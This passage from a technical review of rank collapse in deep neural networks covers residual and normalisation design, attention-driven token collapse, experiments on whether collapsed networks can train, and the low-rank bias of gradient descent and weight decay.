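If $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian of a branch, the Jacobian of two blocks is

$$(I+\beta J_2)(I+\beta J_1) = I + \beta J_1 + \beta J_2 + \beta^2 J_2J_1.$$

Each term corresponds to a path from the input to the output. The identity, which has full rank, comes from the path that skips both blocks. The last term passes through both branches, and rank is lowest in such long products. Skip connections therefore preserve rank by carrying the gradient around the layers that reduce rank.

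Everett tested this in networks of 48 blocks, each 256 units wide. Without skip connections, the rank collapsed. When only every fourth block had a skip connection, the rank fell through the blocks in between and jumped back up at each skip. These jumps do not contradict the theorem that Jacobian rank never rises, because between skips a layer's output is not the only signal travelling forward.

The balance between the two routes depends on $\beta$ and on the initialisation scale $\alpha$, which multiplies the usual size of the starting weights. For a branch with two matrices, the ratio of branch to skip is proportional to $\beta\alpha^2$. A network with $L$ blocks has about $L^k/k!$ paths through $k$ branches. These point in nearly random directions, so their sizes add up like the steps of a random walk, and their combined size relative to the skip path is

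$$\frac{(\beta\alpha^2\sqrt{L})^k}{\sqrt{k!}}.$$

By this argument, the rank depends on the three settings only through $\beta\alpha^2\sqrt{L}$, and starts to fall when that product is about 1. In Everett's measurements, the ratio that kept the rank fixed shrank with depth as $L^{-0.5}$. The linear calculation above gives the same combination, since its spread depends on $\beta\sqrt{L}$.

### Post-Norm and Pre-Norm

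The original transformer normalised the running vector after each addition, which is called Post-Norm. Most current models use Pre-Norm, which normalises only the copy of the running vector that enters each branch.

In Post-Norm, each normalisation resets the running vector to the same length, so the branch-to-skip ratio stays constant and every block lowers the rank further. In Pre-Norm, each branch adds an output of roughly fixed size, so the running vector grows and later branches matter less and less. For ReLU, the vector's squared length after $\ell$ blocks is proportional to $1 + \tfrac12(\beta\alpha^2)^2\ell$. With $\beta = \alpha = 1$, the squared branch-to-skip ratios sum to 384 over 384 blocks in Post-Norm and to about 10 in Pre-Norm. The Pre-Norm total still grows with the logarithm of the depth, so Pre-Norm rank should keep falling, but slowly enough to look level. Everett found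 that Post-Norm rank fell towards zero and that Pre-Norm rank flattened out at a moderate level.

Everett also tested whether Post-Norm networks lose rank because differentiating through a normalisation layer removes one direction from the gradient, a step that every path passes through in Post-Norm. He removed this effect by treating the scale as a constant in the derivative, which leaves the forward pass unchanged. The rank still collapsed, with a difference of at most 0.4% of full rank. Networks without normalisation also lost rank as fast as Post-Norm ones, which fits the ratio explanation, since their ratio is constant too.

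### The CIFAR-10 grid

To test whether this rank matters for training, Everett trained networks of 12 to 384 blocks at several initialisation scales on CIFAR-10, which contains small images in ten classes. Each network had 256 units per layer and $\beta = 1$, and was scored by its best test accuracy over learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.01. Pre-Norm networks kept a Jacobian effective rank above 20% of the width and trained at every depth and initialisation scale. Post-Norm networks lost several points of accuracy when their rank fell moderately. When it fell to 1 to 2% of the width, or about 3 to 5 directions, accuracy dropped towards the 10% expected from guessing.

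The next table gives the highest learning rate at which a network still reached 40% accuracy.

| | 12 blocks | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Norm, every scale | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Post-Norm, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |
| Post-Norm, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | none | none |
| Post-Norm, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | none | none | none |

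The largest usable learning rate falls well before accuracy does. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it drops by a factor of more than 300, yet the best accuracy never falls below 50%.

This is good evidence that Jacobian rank before training predicts which of these networks can train. It is weaker evidence that low rank causes the failures, because Everett changed the rank by changing depth, weight scale and normalisation, which also affect gradient size and update stability. CIFAR-10 is also easy enough that shallow networks already do as well as any network in the grid can, so the grid only shows whether a network trains at all.

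### The second matrix and the shared mean

The activation matrix can collapse for a different reason while the Jacobian keeps its rank. If the branch has only one weight matrix and ends with ReLU, whose outputs have a positive mean, every block adds a vector with the same all-positive component. The sum of these components grows in proportion to depth until it is much larger than the differences between inputs. Everett found that the mean outputs of any two blocks had a cosine of 0.320, close to the predicted $1/\pi$. A second matrix after the ReLU rotates each block's mean to a different random direction, so the cosine drops to about zero and the sum grows only as the square root of depth.

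Everett compared the two designs at the last of 512 blocks, using activation matrices for 512 inputs and a width of 256. In the one-matrix design, the largest singular value accounted for essentially all of the sum of squared singular values, and the effective rank was about 2. In the two-matrix design, it still accounted for 70% of the sum, which gives a stable rank of only about 1.4. By that measure the second network looks almost as collapsed as the first, but its effective rank stayed near half the width.

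Normalisation can prevent this collapse too, but only if it subtracts the mean after the ReLU. Subtracting the mean at the branch input slows the collapse, and rescaling alone doesn't help.

The collapse of the activation matrix to an effective rank of about 2 did no visible harm on CIFAR-10. With Pre-Norm, one-matrix and two-matrix networks reached accuracies within a point of each other at every depth up to 1,000. In the grid, by contrast, a low effective rank in the Jacobian coincided with failure. One plausible reason the activation collapse was harmless is that the dominant direction is a mean common to all inputs, and the skip connections still carry the differences between inputs. Everett leaves open whether a harder task would give the same result.

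The first matrix in the branch usually widens the representation, typically by a factor of four, which helps the branch keep full rank. ReLU zeroes about half the units at any input, so the branch Jacobian has full rank only if the hidden width is at least twice the outer width. At exactly twice, the part of the first matrix that feeds the active units has a smallest singular value close to zero. At four times, its largest singular value is only about six times its smallest.

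### The cost of high rank

Weakening a network's branches can keep its Jacobian rank as high as desired, but its layers then have little influence on one another. In Everett's 48-block network with $\beta = 1$, paths through three branches contributed the most to the size of the Jacobian. With $\beta = 1/\sqrt{L}$, the largest contribution came from the path that skips every block. Everett argues that such a network behaves like a collection of separate shallow networks, because the gradient does little to train layers to build on each other's results. Pre-Norm gradually leads to the same outcome, since its deep blocks are close to the identity. Everett cites findings that removing a single deep layer from a trained Pre-Norm language model reduces performance only slightly, and notes that many leading models keep $\beta = 1$ even though a smaller value would preserve more rank.

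The evidence for this drawback is indirect. Everett measured the size of the gradient along different paths before training, not how well layers work together after training. Small gradients can still have large effects, and neighbouring layers might come to work together step by step without any long paths. In the pretrained language model GPT-2, the branch Jacobians were no longer independent, and their sum was about twice as large as the random-walk argument predicts but about half what full alignment would give. The argument is therefore accurate for untrained networks but only roughly right for trained ones.

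### Attention and the rank across tokens

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and keeps one vector for each. Work on rank collapse in transformers mostly concerns the matrix of token vectors from a single sequence, which collapses when all the vectors become the same. This is separate from collapse across a batch. For example, a network could give every token of one sentence the same vector, and every token of another sentence a second vector perpendicular to the first. Each token matrix would then have rank 1, but an activation matrix with one column per sentence would have rank 2. Adding sentences to a batch doesn't change any token matrix, so results on token rank bear only indirectly on the effects of batch size.

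Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. The weights depend on how well the token's query matches the other tokens' keys, both of which are linear functions of the vectors. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that repeated averaging makes tokens identical extremely fast. If $R$ measures how far the token vectors are from being identical, one attention layer gives

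$$R_{\text{new}} \le C R^3,$$

where $C$ grows with the size of the weights. Averaging alone would shrink $R$ by a roughly constant factor per layer. The cube arises because the differences between tokens also determine the differences between their attention weights, so similar tokens receive nearly identical averages. With $C = 1$ and a starting value of 0.1, $R$ is at most 0.001 after one layer, $10^{-9}$ after two and $10^{-27}$ after three. The guarantee only holds if the weights and the starting value of $R$ are both small enough, although in experiments the collapse was more widespread.

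Dong and colleagues then removed components from three language models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, and ran them on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens each. Without skip connections, the tokens converged quickly in all three models, before and after training. Feedforward layers slow the convergence in theory but made little difference in this test, perhaps because removing the skip connections gave those layers unfamiliar inputs. Layer normalisation, which rescales and shifts each token's vector, doesn't help either. Cirrincione proves that it leaves exact token rank unchanged under mild conditions (*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, 2026), though exact rank can be full even when all tokens point in almost the same direction.

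Skip connections only partly solve the problem. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, showed that with branches of fixed strength, the average correlation between tokens tends to 1 as depth grows. They assumed linear activations and equal attention weights, and the weights are approximately equal at the start of training. For 128 tokens that start out perpendicular, their formulas give a correlation of 0.5 after 7 blocks and 0.97 after 12. If the branches shrink as $1/\sqrt{L}$, the correlation after 12 blocks is only 0.01. The same scaling keeps the Jacobian rank constant in Everett's feedforward networks, although the two results concern different matrices.

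Noci and colleagues also explained how collapsed tokens hinder learning. If all the vectors being averaged are the same, changing the attention weights doesn't change the result, so the gradients for queries and keys are zero. Near collapse, the expected squared gradient of an attention layer's output with respect to its query weights is proportional to $(1-\rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between tokens. At $\rho = 0.97$ this is about a thousandth of its value for uncorrelated tokens. At the same correlation, the expected squared gradient for the value weights, which transform the vectors before the averaging, is over a hundred times larger than for uncorrelated tokens. On a German-to-English translation task, a transformer without normalisation and with residual branches scaled by $1/\sqrt{L}$ scored 32.8 with plain stochastic gradient descent, against 31.4 for the standard Post-Norm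 design. Sharpening the attention weights as well raised the score to 35.7, so most of the improvement came from the larger query and key gradients rather than from branch scaling.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) identifies a collapse within a single attention layer as the sequence gets longer, which speeds up the collapse with depth. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) analyses rank collapse together with entropy collapse, in which each token attends to very few others. Large initial query and key weights cause entropy collapse, so avoiding both problems means choosing the branch strength and the scale of those weights together.

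Collapse also seems hard to reverse. In *Force without transmission* (2026), researchers collapsed small transformers by weakening their skip connections, then continued training copies with extra loss terms that rewarded higher token rank. None of these terms reversed the collapse. A loss can change the weights only through the gradient, which must pass back through the collapsed blocks.

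## Does a collapsed layer stop a network from learning?

Low rank before training could be harmless, because training changes the weights and might restore the lost directions. Whether it does depends on the gradients a collapsed network receives.

### Directional gradient vanishing

Let $h_i$ be the last hidden layer's outputs for input $i$, and $w_k$ the weights that turn them into the score for class $k$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on example $i$ with respect to these weights is

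$$\nabla_{w_k}\ell_i = e_{i,k}\,h_i,$$

where $e_{i,k}$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score. If the activation matrix has rank one, every $h_i$ is a multiple $t_i v$ of the same vector $v$, so every gradient for $w_k$ is a multiple of $v$ too. Scaled to unit length, the gradients for a picture of a cat and a picture of a truck are identical up to sign. Daneshmand and colleagues call this directional gradient vanishing. In ordinary gradient vanishing, the gradients point in a useful direction but are too small to make progress.

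One test of this idea was to train VGG-19, a 19-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. Without batch normalisation, the gradients lined up perfectly and the network did not learn. Raising the learning rate a hundredfold did not help, though it should have if the gradients were merely small. Replacing the photographs with random noise barely changed the course of training, so the updates hardly depended on the images.

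The updates still depend somewhat on the input through $t_i$, and on the label through $e_{i,k}$. The result covers only the final weights, and earlier layers may receive inputs that have not collapsed. In a deep linear network, however, the gradient for an early layer passes back through the later layers, whose product is close to rank one. Every example then changes the early layer's output along the same direction, so at first the layer can learn only one weighted combination of its inputs.

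A rank-one layer, which reduces each input to a single number $t$, can in principle still separate many classes. If the score for class $k$ is $2kt - k^2$, the class whose number is nearest to $t$ scores highest, so $t$ alone can encode ten classes. This requires constant terms (biases) in the final layer, and the earlier layers must have made $t$ depend on the class. In a random collapsed network $t$ does not depend on the class, and the gradients do little to change that.

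Partial collapse slows learning rather than stopping it. If only the final layer learns, with a squared-error loss, gradient descent reduces the error along the $k$-th direction at a rate proportional to $\sigma_k^2$, and the largest stable learning rate is inversely proportional to $\sigma_1^2$. Cutting that error by a factor of $e$ therefore takes roughly $(\sigma_1/\sigma_k)^2$ steps. For the very wide ReLU network with 128 perpendicular inputs described earlier, this is about 900 steps at layer 10 and 30,000 at layer 100, even though every singular value at both depths is at least 0.0001. The speed of learning here depends on the ratios between singular values, which a fixed threshold does not measure.

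### Changing the rank before training

Daneshmand and colleagues first showed that rank collapse correlates with failure to learn. They trained ReLU networks with 128 units per layer on Fashion-MNIST for 75 epochs (passes through the training data), choosing the best learning rate for each network. In networks without batch normalisation that had more than about 10 layers, the last hidden layer had collapsed before training began, and the networks learned almost nothing. Networks with batch normalisation kept a high rank and lost only a little training accuracy at a depth of 32 layers.

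They then raised the rank of plain networks directly, with a short pre-training step that uses images but no labels. It adjusts the weights by gradient ascent on

$$r = \frac{\left(\sum_k \sigma_k^2\right)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^4},$$

where the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the activation matrix for a small batch of training images. This quantity, often called the participation ratio, is at least the stable rank and at most its square, and it never exceeds the exact rank. On CIFAR-10, with ReLU networks 128 units wide and a batch size of 64, the pre-trained plain networks slowed down much less with depth than ordinary ones. At large depth they also reduced the loss faster than batch-normalised networks. On Fashion-MNIST, at a depth of 32 layers, 75 pre-training iterations gave a higher rank and faster learning than 25.

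That graded response is good evidence that the pre-training works, but pre-training changes more than rank. The participation ratio does not depend on the overall size of the activations, so maximising it can also alter the size of the weights and gradients. The pre-trained weights are also no longer independent random numbers, and they already reflect the training images. Exploding gradients in batch-normalised networks further complicate the comparison. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) attributes the failure of such networks beyond about 50 layers mainly to this explosion, which is already significant at 10 to 50 layers. Meterez and colleagues found that removing it made deep batch-normalised networks train more stably. High rank alone therefore does not make a network easy to train, and part of the pre-trained networks' advantage may come from the exploding gradients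 of the networks they were compared with.

Daneshmand and colleagues tried the opposite intervention, lowering the rank of batch-normalised networks by changing their starting weights. The starting weights for a layer of size $d$ are usually uniform between $-1/\sqrt d$ and $1/\sqrt d$. They drew the weights between 0 and $2/\sqrt d$ instead, which keeps the variance the same but makes every weight positive. With these weights, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 could not fit CIFAR-10 even with batch normalisation, and the rank of VGG-19's last hidden layer fell sharply. This result counts against explanations in which batch normalisation speeds up training regardless of the starting weights.

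The experiment with positive weights is weaker evidence about rank, because positive weights have a large effect themselves. They share a mean of $1/\sqrt d$, which adds a rank-one component to each weight matrix. In a fully connected layer with 512 inputs and 512 units, this component has a singular value of about 23, while the largest singular value of the random remainder is about 1.2. Every unit therefore computes nearly the same sum of its inputs, and batch normalisation cannot undo this because it rescales each unit separately. The average squared weight is also four times larger. Low activation rank, nearly redundant units and altered gradients all occur together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

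### Does the starting rank last?

In the 32-layer Fashion-MNIST networks, Daneshmand and colleagues found that stochastic gradient descent largely preserved the initial participation ratio. Networks that started with a higher ratio kept a higher one and learned faster, while the ratio stayed low in batch-normalised networks with positive starting weights.

In a follow-up, *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks*, Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach (2021) trained plain ReLU networks with 800 units per layer and 15 to 75 layers on CIFAR-10, using batches of 500. They measured how far the last layer's representations of different inputs were from being perpendicular and equally long. For $n$ inputs, the square of their measure equals $1/r - 1/n$, so it carries the same information as the participation ratio. Networks that started further from perpendicular had a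 higher training loss after 30 epochs. The networks spent many steps pulling the representations apart before they began to classify, and initial weights that made the representations perpendicular prevented the slowdown with depth. In both studies, a low starting rank delayed learning, but only the first suggests that the rank stays low.

Training can also lower the rank. Chang and Lin (2019), in *Vanishing Nodes*, trained tanh networks of 100 layers and 500 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They measured collapse as the reciprocal of the participation ratio, computed after subtracting each unit's mean over the inputs. This measure equals 1 at complete collapse. At a learning rate of 0.01, it could climb to 1 during training. At lower rates, it rose and then fell, ending above its initial value.

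### Holding the gradient size fixed

Chang and Lin also tried to separate collapse from gradient size. They made each starting weight matrix the product of two random matrices with an inner dimension of 30, and scaled it so that gradients neither vanished nor exploded. In a tanh network with 50 layers of 500 units, this produced almost complete collapse at the start, but the gradients were about the same size as in a network with ordinary Gaussian weights.

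The ordinary network learned all four tasks. The collapsed one learned to compute the logical AND of two bits, but failed on a four-class version of that task, on XOR (whether exactly one of two bits is 1) and on MNIST. On XOR, the ordinary network reached 100% test accuracy in about 5 epochs, while the collapsed one had not passed 90% after 100. Its success on AND makes sense because a single weighted sum of the bits and a threshold can compute AND but not XOR. This is stronger evidence that collapse itself obstructs learning, although the intervention also lowers the rank of the weight matrices.

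In a larger experiment on MNIST, 13,101 of 31,680 runs at depths of 25 to 500 layers failed to reach 90% training accuracy within 100 epochs. After training, the collapse measure averaged 0.995 in the failed networks and 0.32 in the successful ones. A value of 0.32 corresponds to a participation ratio of about 3, so successful networks did not need many strong directions. Keeping the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training let all 20 runs succeed at 500 layers with a learning rate of 0.01. Orthogonal starting weights alone did not achieve this. The constraint also prevents the weights from growing, so it controls stability as well as rank.

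A collapsed layer does not always stop a network from learning. Everett's one-matrix networks trained well on CIFAR-10 despite their collapsed activations. Without normalisation, they failed by a depth of about 50 blocks, while the two-matrix networks lasted until about 100. Everett found that activations grew exponentially with depth, twice as fast in the one-matrix networks as in the two-matrix networks. Since normalisation prevented the failures without removing the collapse, the size of the activations, rather than their rank, probably caused the failures.

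### Following rank through 4,084 training runs

Gowda and Mittal tracked rank throughout training instead of changing it. They trained each network to imitate a fixed linear map from 64 numbers to 64 numbers, using only 32 examples. Across 4,084 runs, they varied the architecture, depth, activation function, optimiser and the rank of the target map. At selected epochs, they computed the stable and effective ranks of every layer's activations for training inputs and recorded the lowest value in any layer.

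They sorted the runs into four types. In the first, the stable rank stayed above 1.5 throughout. In collapse-and-recovery runs, it fell to 1.5 or below but finished above 1.5 and more than 0.1 above its lowest point. In persistent low-rank runs, it fell to 1.5 or below and did not meet both of those recovery conditions. The fourth type, in the last row of the table, contains runs that met the stricter definition of destructive collapse given earlier, which uses both stable and effective rank.

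| Rank during training | Runs | Mean stable rank | Median loss | Runs with a loss below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistently high | 1,746 | 7.81 | 0.089 | 35.11% |
| Collapse and recovery | 187 | 2.79 | 0.00001 | 82.89% |
| Persistently low | 1,045 | 1.17 | 0.022 | 40.96% |
| Persistently rank-one | 1,106 | 1.00 | 0.368 | 0.90% |

Persistently rank-one runs almost never succeeded, but success did not rise steadily with rank. Persistently low-rank runs did slightly better than persistently high-rank ones. After Gowda and Mittal adjusted for architecture, optimiser, activation function, depth and target rank, low-rank runs did worse, with odds of success 0.29 times those of high-rank runs. The odds for rank-one runs were 0.0055 times those of high-rank runs. Networks with sine activations almost never collapsed, yet rarely succeeded.

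These figures are associations. The types depend on the rank at the final epoch, so they partly describe the outcome they are supposed to explain. All 152 runs whose loss exploded above 100 were in the rank-one group, but exploding activations tend to have one dominant direction, so failure can also cause low rank. The statistical adjustment also did not account for the starting weights. Gowda and Mittal repeated 2,268 of the configurations with three random seeds, and half of these runs started with rank-one weight matrices. Of those, 54.4% ended in the rank-one group, against 29.3% of runs with standard weights. All 2,846 rank-one runs in this repeated set already had a stable rank of at most 1.05 after one gradient step. The experiment therefore mostly shows that networks that start collapsed tend to stay collapsed, not that training causes the collapse.

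The other settings predict success well without any information about how rank changed during training. A model given only the architecture, optimiser, activation function, depth and target rank scored a successful run above a failed one 94.6% of the time. Adding the type of rank trajectory raised this to 96.6%. The optimiser had an especially large effect because every run used a learning rate of 0.001, at which plain gradient descent succeeded far less often than Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

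Early changes in rank are still somewhat predictive of success. Of the 618 networks whose rank was recovering a quarter of the way through training, 35.8% went on to succeed, compared with 4.9% of the 930 that were stuck. This comparison avoids using the final rank, but it does not adjust for the other settings.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 add real images and more architectures. Among 192 plain convolutional networks, 41 met the definition of destructive collapse, and all scored about 10%, no better than guessing. Gowda and Mittal chose the definition using the same 192 networks, so this is a consistency check, not an independent test. One convolutional network had a stable rank of 1.05 but an effective rank of about 10 in its lowest-rank layer, and it reached 90.35% test accuracy. Eighteen networks kept a high stable rank but failed because their gradients had shrunk to zero. Low stable rank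 alone is therefore a poor warning sign, and high rank does not guarantee learning. Only a collapse on both measures consistently accompanied failure.

### Trying to repair a collapsed transformer

The failed repairs in *Force without transmission*, mentioned in the previous section, help show what a collapsed network needs in order to learn again. The networks were small language models with 12 or 24 blocks and 9 to 11 million parameters. Rank here means the stable rank of the matrix of token vectors in one block, after subtracting the average token vector, for sequences of up to 256 tokens.

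The researchers trained each network normally for 1,500 steps, then reduced the strength of its skip connections from 1 to 0.02 over the next 1,500. The tokens collapsed, and the loss rose to about that of a model that predicts only from how often each token occurs. The researchers saved the collapsed networks and continued training copies with extra loss terms that rewarded higher rank. One term's gradient faded as the rank approached 1, while another's kept a constant size. At the weights, the fading gradient was about 0.3% of the size of the main loss's gradient, and the constant one about 9%. Neither term restored the rank in any of eight networks, even when the researchers made the stronger one ten times larger. A repeat with ten new networks gave the same result.

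Too little gradient reached the weights that needed to change. The query and key weights received almost no gradient from the main loss. Noci and colleagues derived this effect for untrained transformers, but here it occurred in networks that had already learned something. The added term had a strong gradient in the first blocks, but its gradient was hundreds of times weaker in the last blocks, where the collapse became complete. The term spread the tokens apart near the input, but later blocks averaged them together again.

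Gradually restoring the skip connections to full strength recovered the rank in all 18 networks. When the researchers restored them in a single step, the gradient on the query and key weights rose at least ten-million-fold before any weight had changed, but in most networks the rank recovered only after further training. Collapse began at a skip connection strength of 0.02 to 0.03, but recovery required much stronger connections, and the 24-block networks recovered only at full strength. The longer a 12-block network had been collapsed, the longer it took to recover after a partial restoration.

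The experiment does not show that rewarding rank fails in general, because restoring the skip connections changes the architecture as well as the rank, and the added loss terms had to work while the cause of the collapse was still in place. In a second test, multiplying the learning rate by 16 for 200 steps, with the skip connections intact, also collapsed the tokens. Gradients still reached the query and key weights, and all eight networks recovered their rank without treatment. These networks differed from the ones that stayed collapsed in whether useful gradients could reach their weights, not in how low the rank had fallen.

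Recovering the rank did not fully restore performance either. After the researchers put the skip connections back, the networks' loss was still 0.21 to 0.56 higher than that of healthy networks at the same step, though lost training time may explain part of the gap.

In all these experiments, the harm is that networks fail to fit the training data or fit it slowly. None of the experiments compares networks that fit the training data equally well but differ in rank, so they are evidence about trainability, not about why a network that has learned its training data does worse on new data.

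## What does training do to rank?

Training often lowers the rank of healthy networks too, even when nothing in the loss rewards low rank. Researchers understand this low-rank bias best in deep linear networks, where the map from inputs to outputs is a single matrix, the product of all the weight matrices.

### Why depth holds back small singular values

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, worked out how the singular values of this product matrix change during training. They assumed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and balanced starting weights, which give every layer the same singular values. Small random weights are approximately balanced. In a network with $L$ layers, a singular value $\sigma$ of the product matrix then changes at the rate

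$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = L\,\sigma^{2-2/L}\,g,$$

where $g$ is the pull of the training data, the amount by which the loss falls per unit increase in $\sigma$.

The power of $\sigma$ comes from using the chain rule twice. Each layer contributes a factor $s = \sigma^{1/L}$. A small change in one layer's factor changes $\sigma$ by $s^{L-1}$ times as much, so the gradient that reaches the layer is $g\,s^{L-1}$. The layer moves by that amount, which changes $\sigma$ by $g\,s^{2L-2}$. Adding up the $L$ layers gives $L\,s^{2L-2}g$, which is the equation above.

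The table applies it with a constant pull of 1.

| Depth | Speed at $\sigma = 0.01$ | Speed at $\sigma = 1$ | Time from 0.01 to 1 | Time from 0.0001 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 4 | 4.5 | 49.5 |

At depth 2, a singular value of 1 grows 100 times faster than one of 0.01, so the ratio between them stays the same. At depth 4, the larger one grows 1,000 times faster, so the ratio increases. A singular value that starts at 0.0001 takes about eleven times as long to reach 1 at depth 4 as at depth 2.

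Arora and colleagues tested the effect on matrix completion, which means filling in a table from some of its entries. The known entries are the training data and the missing ones are the test data. They trained linear networks of depth 2, 3 and 4 on random 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. When few entries were known, depths 3 and 4 recovered the missing ones much more accurately than depth 2, and their product matrices had a lower effective rank. When many were known, all three depths did well. The bias towards low rank suited this task because the true matrices had low rank by design.

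Under the equation, weak directions grow later, but they still grow. If the data fully determine the target matrix, the singular value for each of its directions keeps growing until it reaches the target value. Low rank results when more than one matrix fits the data, or when training stops before the slow directions have grown.

### Why a small norm does not explain it

Before this work, other researchers had conjectured that gradient descent on a product of two matrices picks the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a simple case in which no norm of any kind can describe the choice. The task is to complete a 2 by 2 matrix with three known entries:

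$$W = \begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant is −1 for every $x$, so the exact rank is always 2 and the two singular values always multiply to 1. At $x = 0$ both singular values equal 1, so the nuclear norm is at its minimum and the effective rank is 2. At $x = 10$ the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1, and the effective rank is 1.06. Minimising a norm therefore keeps $x$ small, while minimising effective rank pushes it towards infinity.

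Under the same assumptions of gradient flow and balanced weights, the determinant of the product matrix never changes sign during training. With common random starting weights, it is positive half the time. When it is positive, training must bring the bottom-right entry close to 0 while $x$ times that entry stays above the product of the other two, which is close to 1, so $x$ must grow without limit. Razin and Cohen prove that every norm then goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero, while the effective rank falls towards 1. The result holds at any depth of 2 or more. Their proof that the loss does reach zero covers only one special starting point at depth 2, but they saw the same behaviour in experiments with deeper networks.

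The example rules out norms as a general explanation. Razin and Cohen hypothesise that gradient descent always minimises rank, but the example does not prove this.

### Depth and rank in nonlinear networks

A ReLU network has no single product matrix, so a theory of its rank has to be based on another object. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (2022) identifies settings in which gradient flow favours low-rank solutions in deep ReLU networks. In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021) experimentally measured the last hidden layer's activations on test inputs.

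Huh and colleagues scaled each input's activation vector to length one and computed the Gram matrix, which contains the cosines between all pairs of inputs. Its singular values are the squares of those of the scaled activation matrix, so its effective rank is lower than that matrix's. They also report the entropy without taking its exponential, so a value of 2.2 on their scale is an effective rank of about 9, and 1.4 is about 4.

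Huh and colleagues found a bias towards low rank in networks before any training. They drew 4,096 sets of random weights at each depth from 1 to 16, with 32 units per layer, and computed the Gram matrix for 256 random inputs. The Gram matrices of deeper networks had a lower effective rank, with both linear and ReLU units, as the theory of random matrix products predicts.

Huh and colleagues then trained networks to zero training error on data from a linear map of known rank. Training moved the effective rank towards that of the true map, but deeper networks still ended with a lower rank than shallow ones. Networks of depth 4 or 8 did best on held-out data. Deeper networks also had lower rank with seven activation functions and with six ways of searching for weights, including random search, which keeps the best of 100,000 random networks. Huh and colleagues therefore suspect that gradient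 descent is only part of the cause. They conjecture that low-rank functions take up a larger share of the possible weight settings as depth increases.

Starting rank did not explain why deeper networks finished training with lower rank. Huh and colleagues gave shallow linear networks starting weights with the same low-rank distribution as a 32-layer network, and the shallow networks still finished with a higher rank than the deep ones. However, the target map had rank 24, and the deepest networks did not fit the training data completely. In a similar experiment, deep ReLU networks failed to fit high-rank linear maps that shallow ones fitted perfectly, despite a wide search over training settings. So part of the low rank in very deep networks reflects an incomplete fit.

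Adding ReLU layers also lets a network compute more functions, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of depth on test error. Huh and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing each weight matrix with a product of several, which leaves the set of possible functions unchanged. They compared this expansion with direct ways of lowering rank in a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers.

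| Change to the network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 57.0% |
| Low-rank starting weights | 86.8% | 57.2% |
| Penalty on effective rank | 86.9% | 57.2% |
| Penalty on stable rank | 87.6% | 58.3% |
| Expansion by a factor of 2 | 89.1% | 61.2% |
| Expansion by a factor of 4 | 89.0% | 63.5% |
| Expansion by a factor of 8 | 88.0% | 61.5% |

On CIFAR-100, the expanded network overfitted less, and most singular values of its Gram matrix were close to zero. On ImageNet, expansion raised test accuracy by 1.8 points for the 8-layer AlexNet and 0.4 for ResNet-18, and it did not help ResNet-34 or deeper ResNets. These results fit the idea that a moderate low-rank bias suits natural images and too much is harmful. But penalising effective rank directly barely helped, so the gain from expansion may have another cause, such as the faster training that earlier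 work found in linear networks. The accuracies are the best test results at any point in training, so they overstate the performance of every method.

### What weight decay favours at great depth

Weight decay has much the same effect as adding a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. For a linear network with $L$ layers, the smallest sum of squares that can produce a matrix with singular values $\sigma_k$ is

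$$L\sum_k \sigma_k^{2/L}.$$

A singular value of 1 adds 1 to the per-layer penalty at any depth, while a singular value of 0.01 adds 0.01 at depth 2, 0.1 at depth 4 and 0.63 at depth 20. In a very deep network, every non-zero singular value adds nearly the same amount, so the per-layer penalty approaches the number of non-zero singular values, which is the rank.

*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* extends this to ReLU networks through the bottleneck rank. If a function has bottleneck rank $k$, a deep network can compress its input to $k$ numbers in its early layers, pass them along unchanged, and compute the output from them at the end. Each middle layer needs only $k$ weights equal to 1, so its squared weights sum to $k$. As depth grows, the middle layers make up almost the whole network, so the smallest possible sum of squared weights, averaged over layers, is at most $k$ in the limit.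 It is also at least the largest rank of the function's Jacobian. Jacot, who wrote the paper, conjectures that this average converges to the bottleneck rank.

At very large depths, this bias is too strong. A function with a bottleneck rank of 1 can fit any finite training set by projecting the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide, then mapping that line to a curve through the required outputs. If the dataset stays fixed and the depth $L$ keeps growing, the best network under weight decay is therefore approximately rank one, even if the true function has a higher rank. For any fixed evaluation batch with differing outputs, the ratio of the second-largest to the largest singular value of the activation matrix shrinks at least as fast as $L^{-1/4}$ in at least one hidden layer. This bound is weak, since making the network sixteen times deeper only halves it. With more training data, the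 problem appears at a greater depth, and the analysis suggests that an intermediate range of depths recovers the true rank.

These theorems describe the networks with the lowest regularised loss. They do not show that gradient descent finds them.

### Neural collapse

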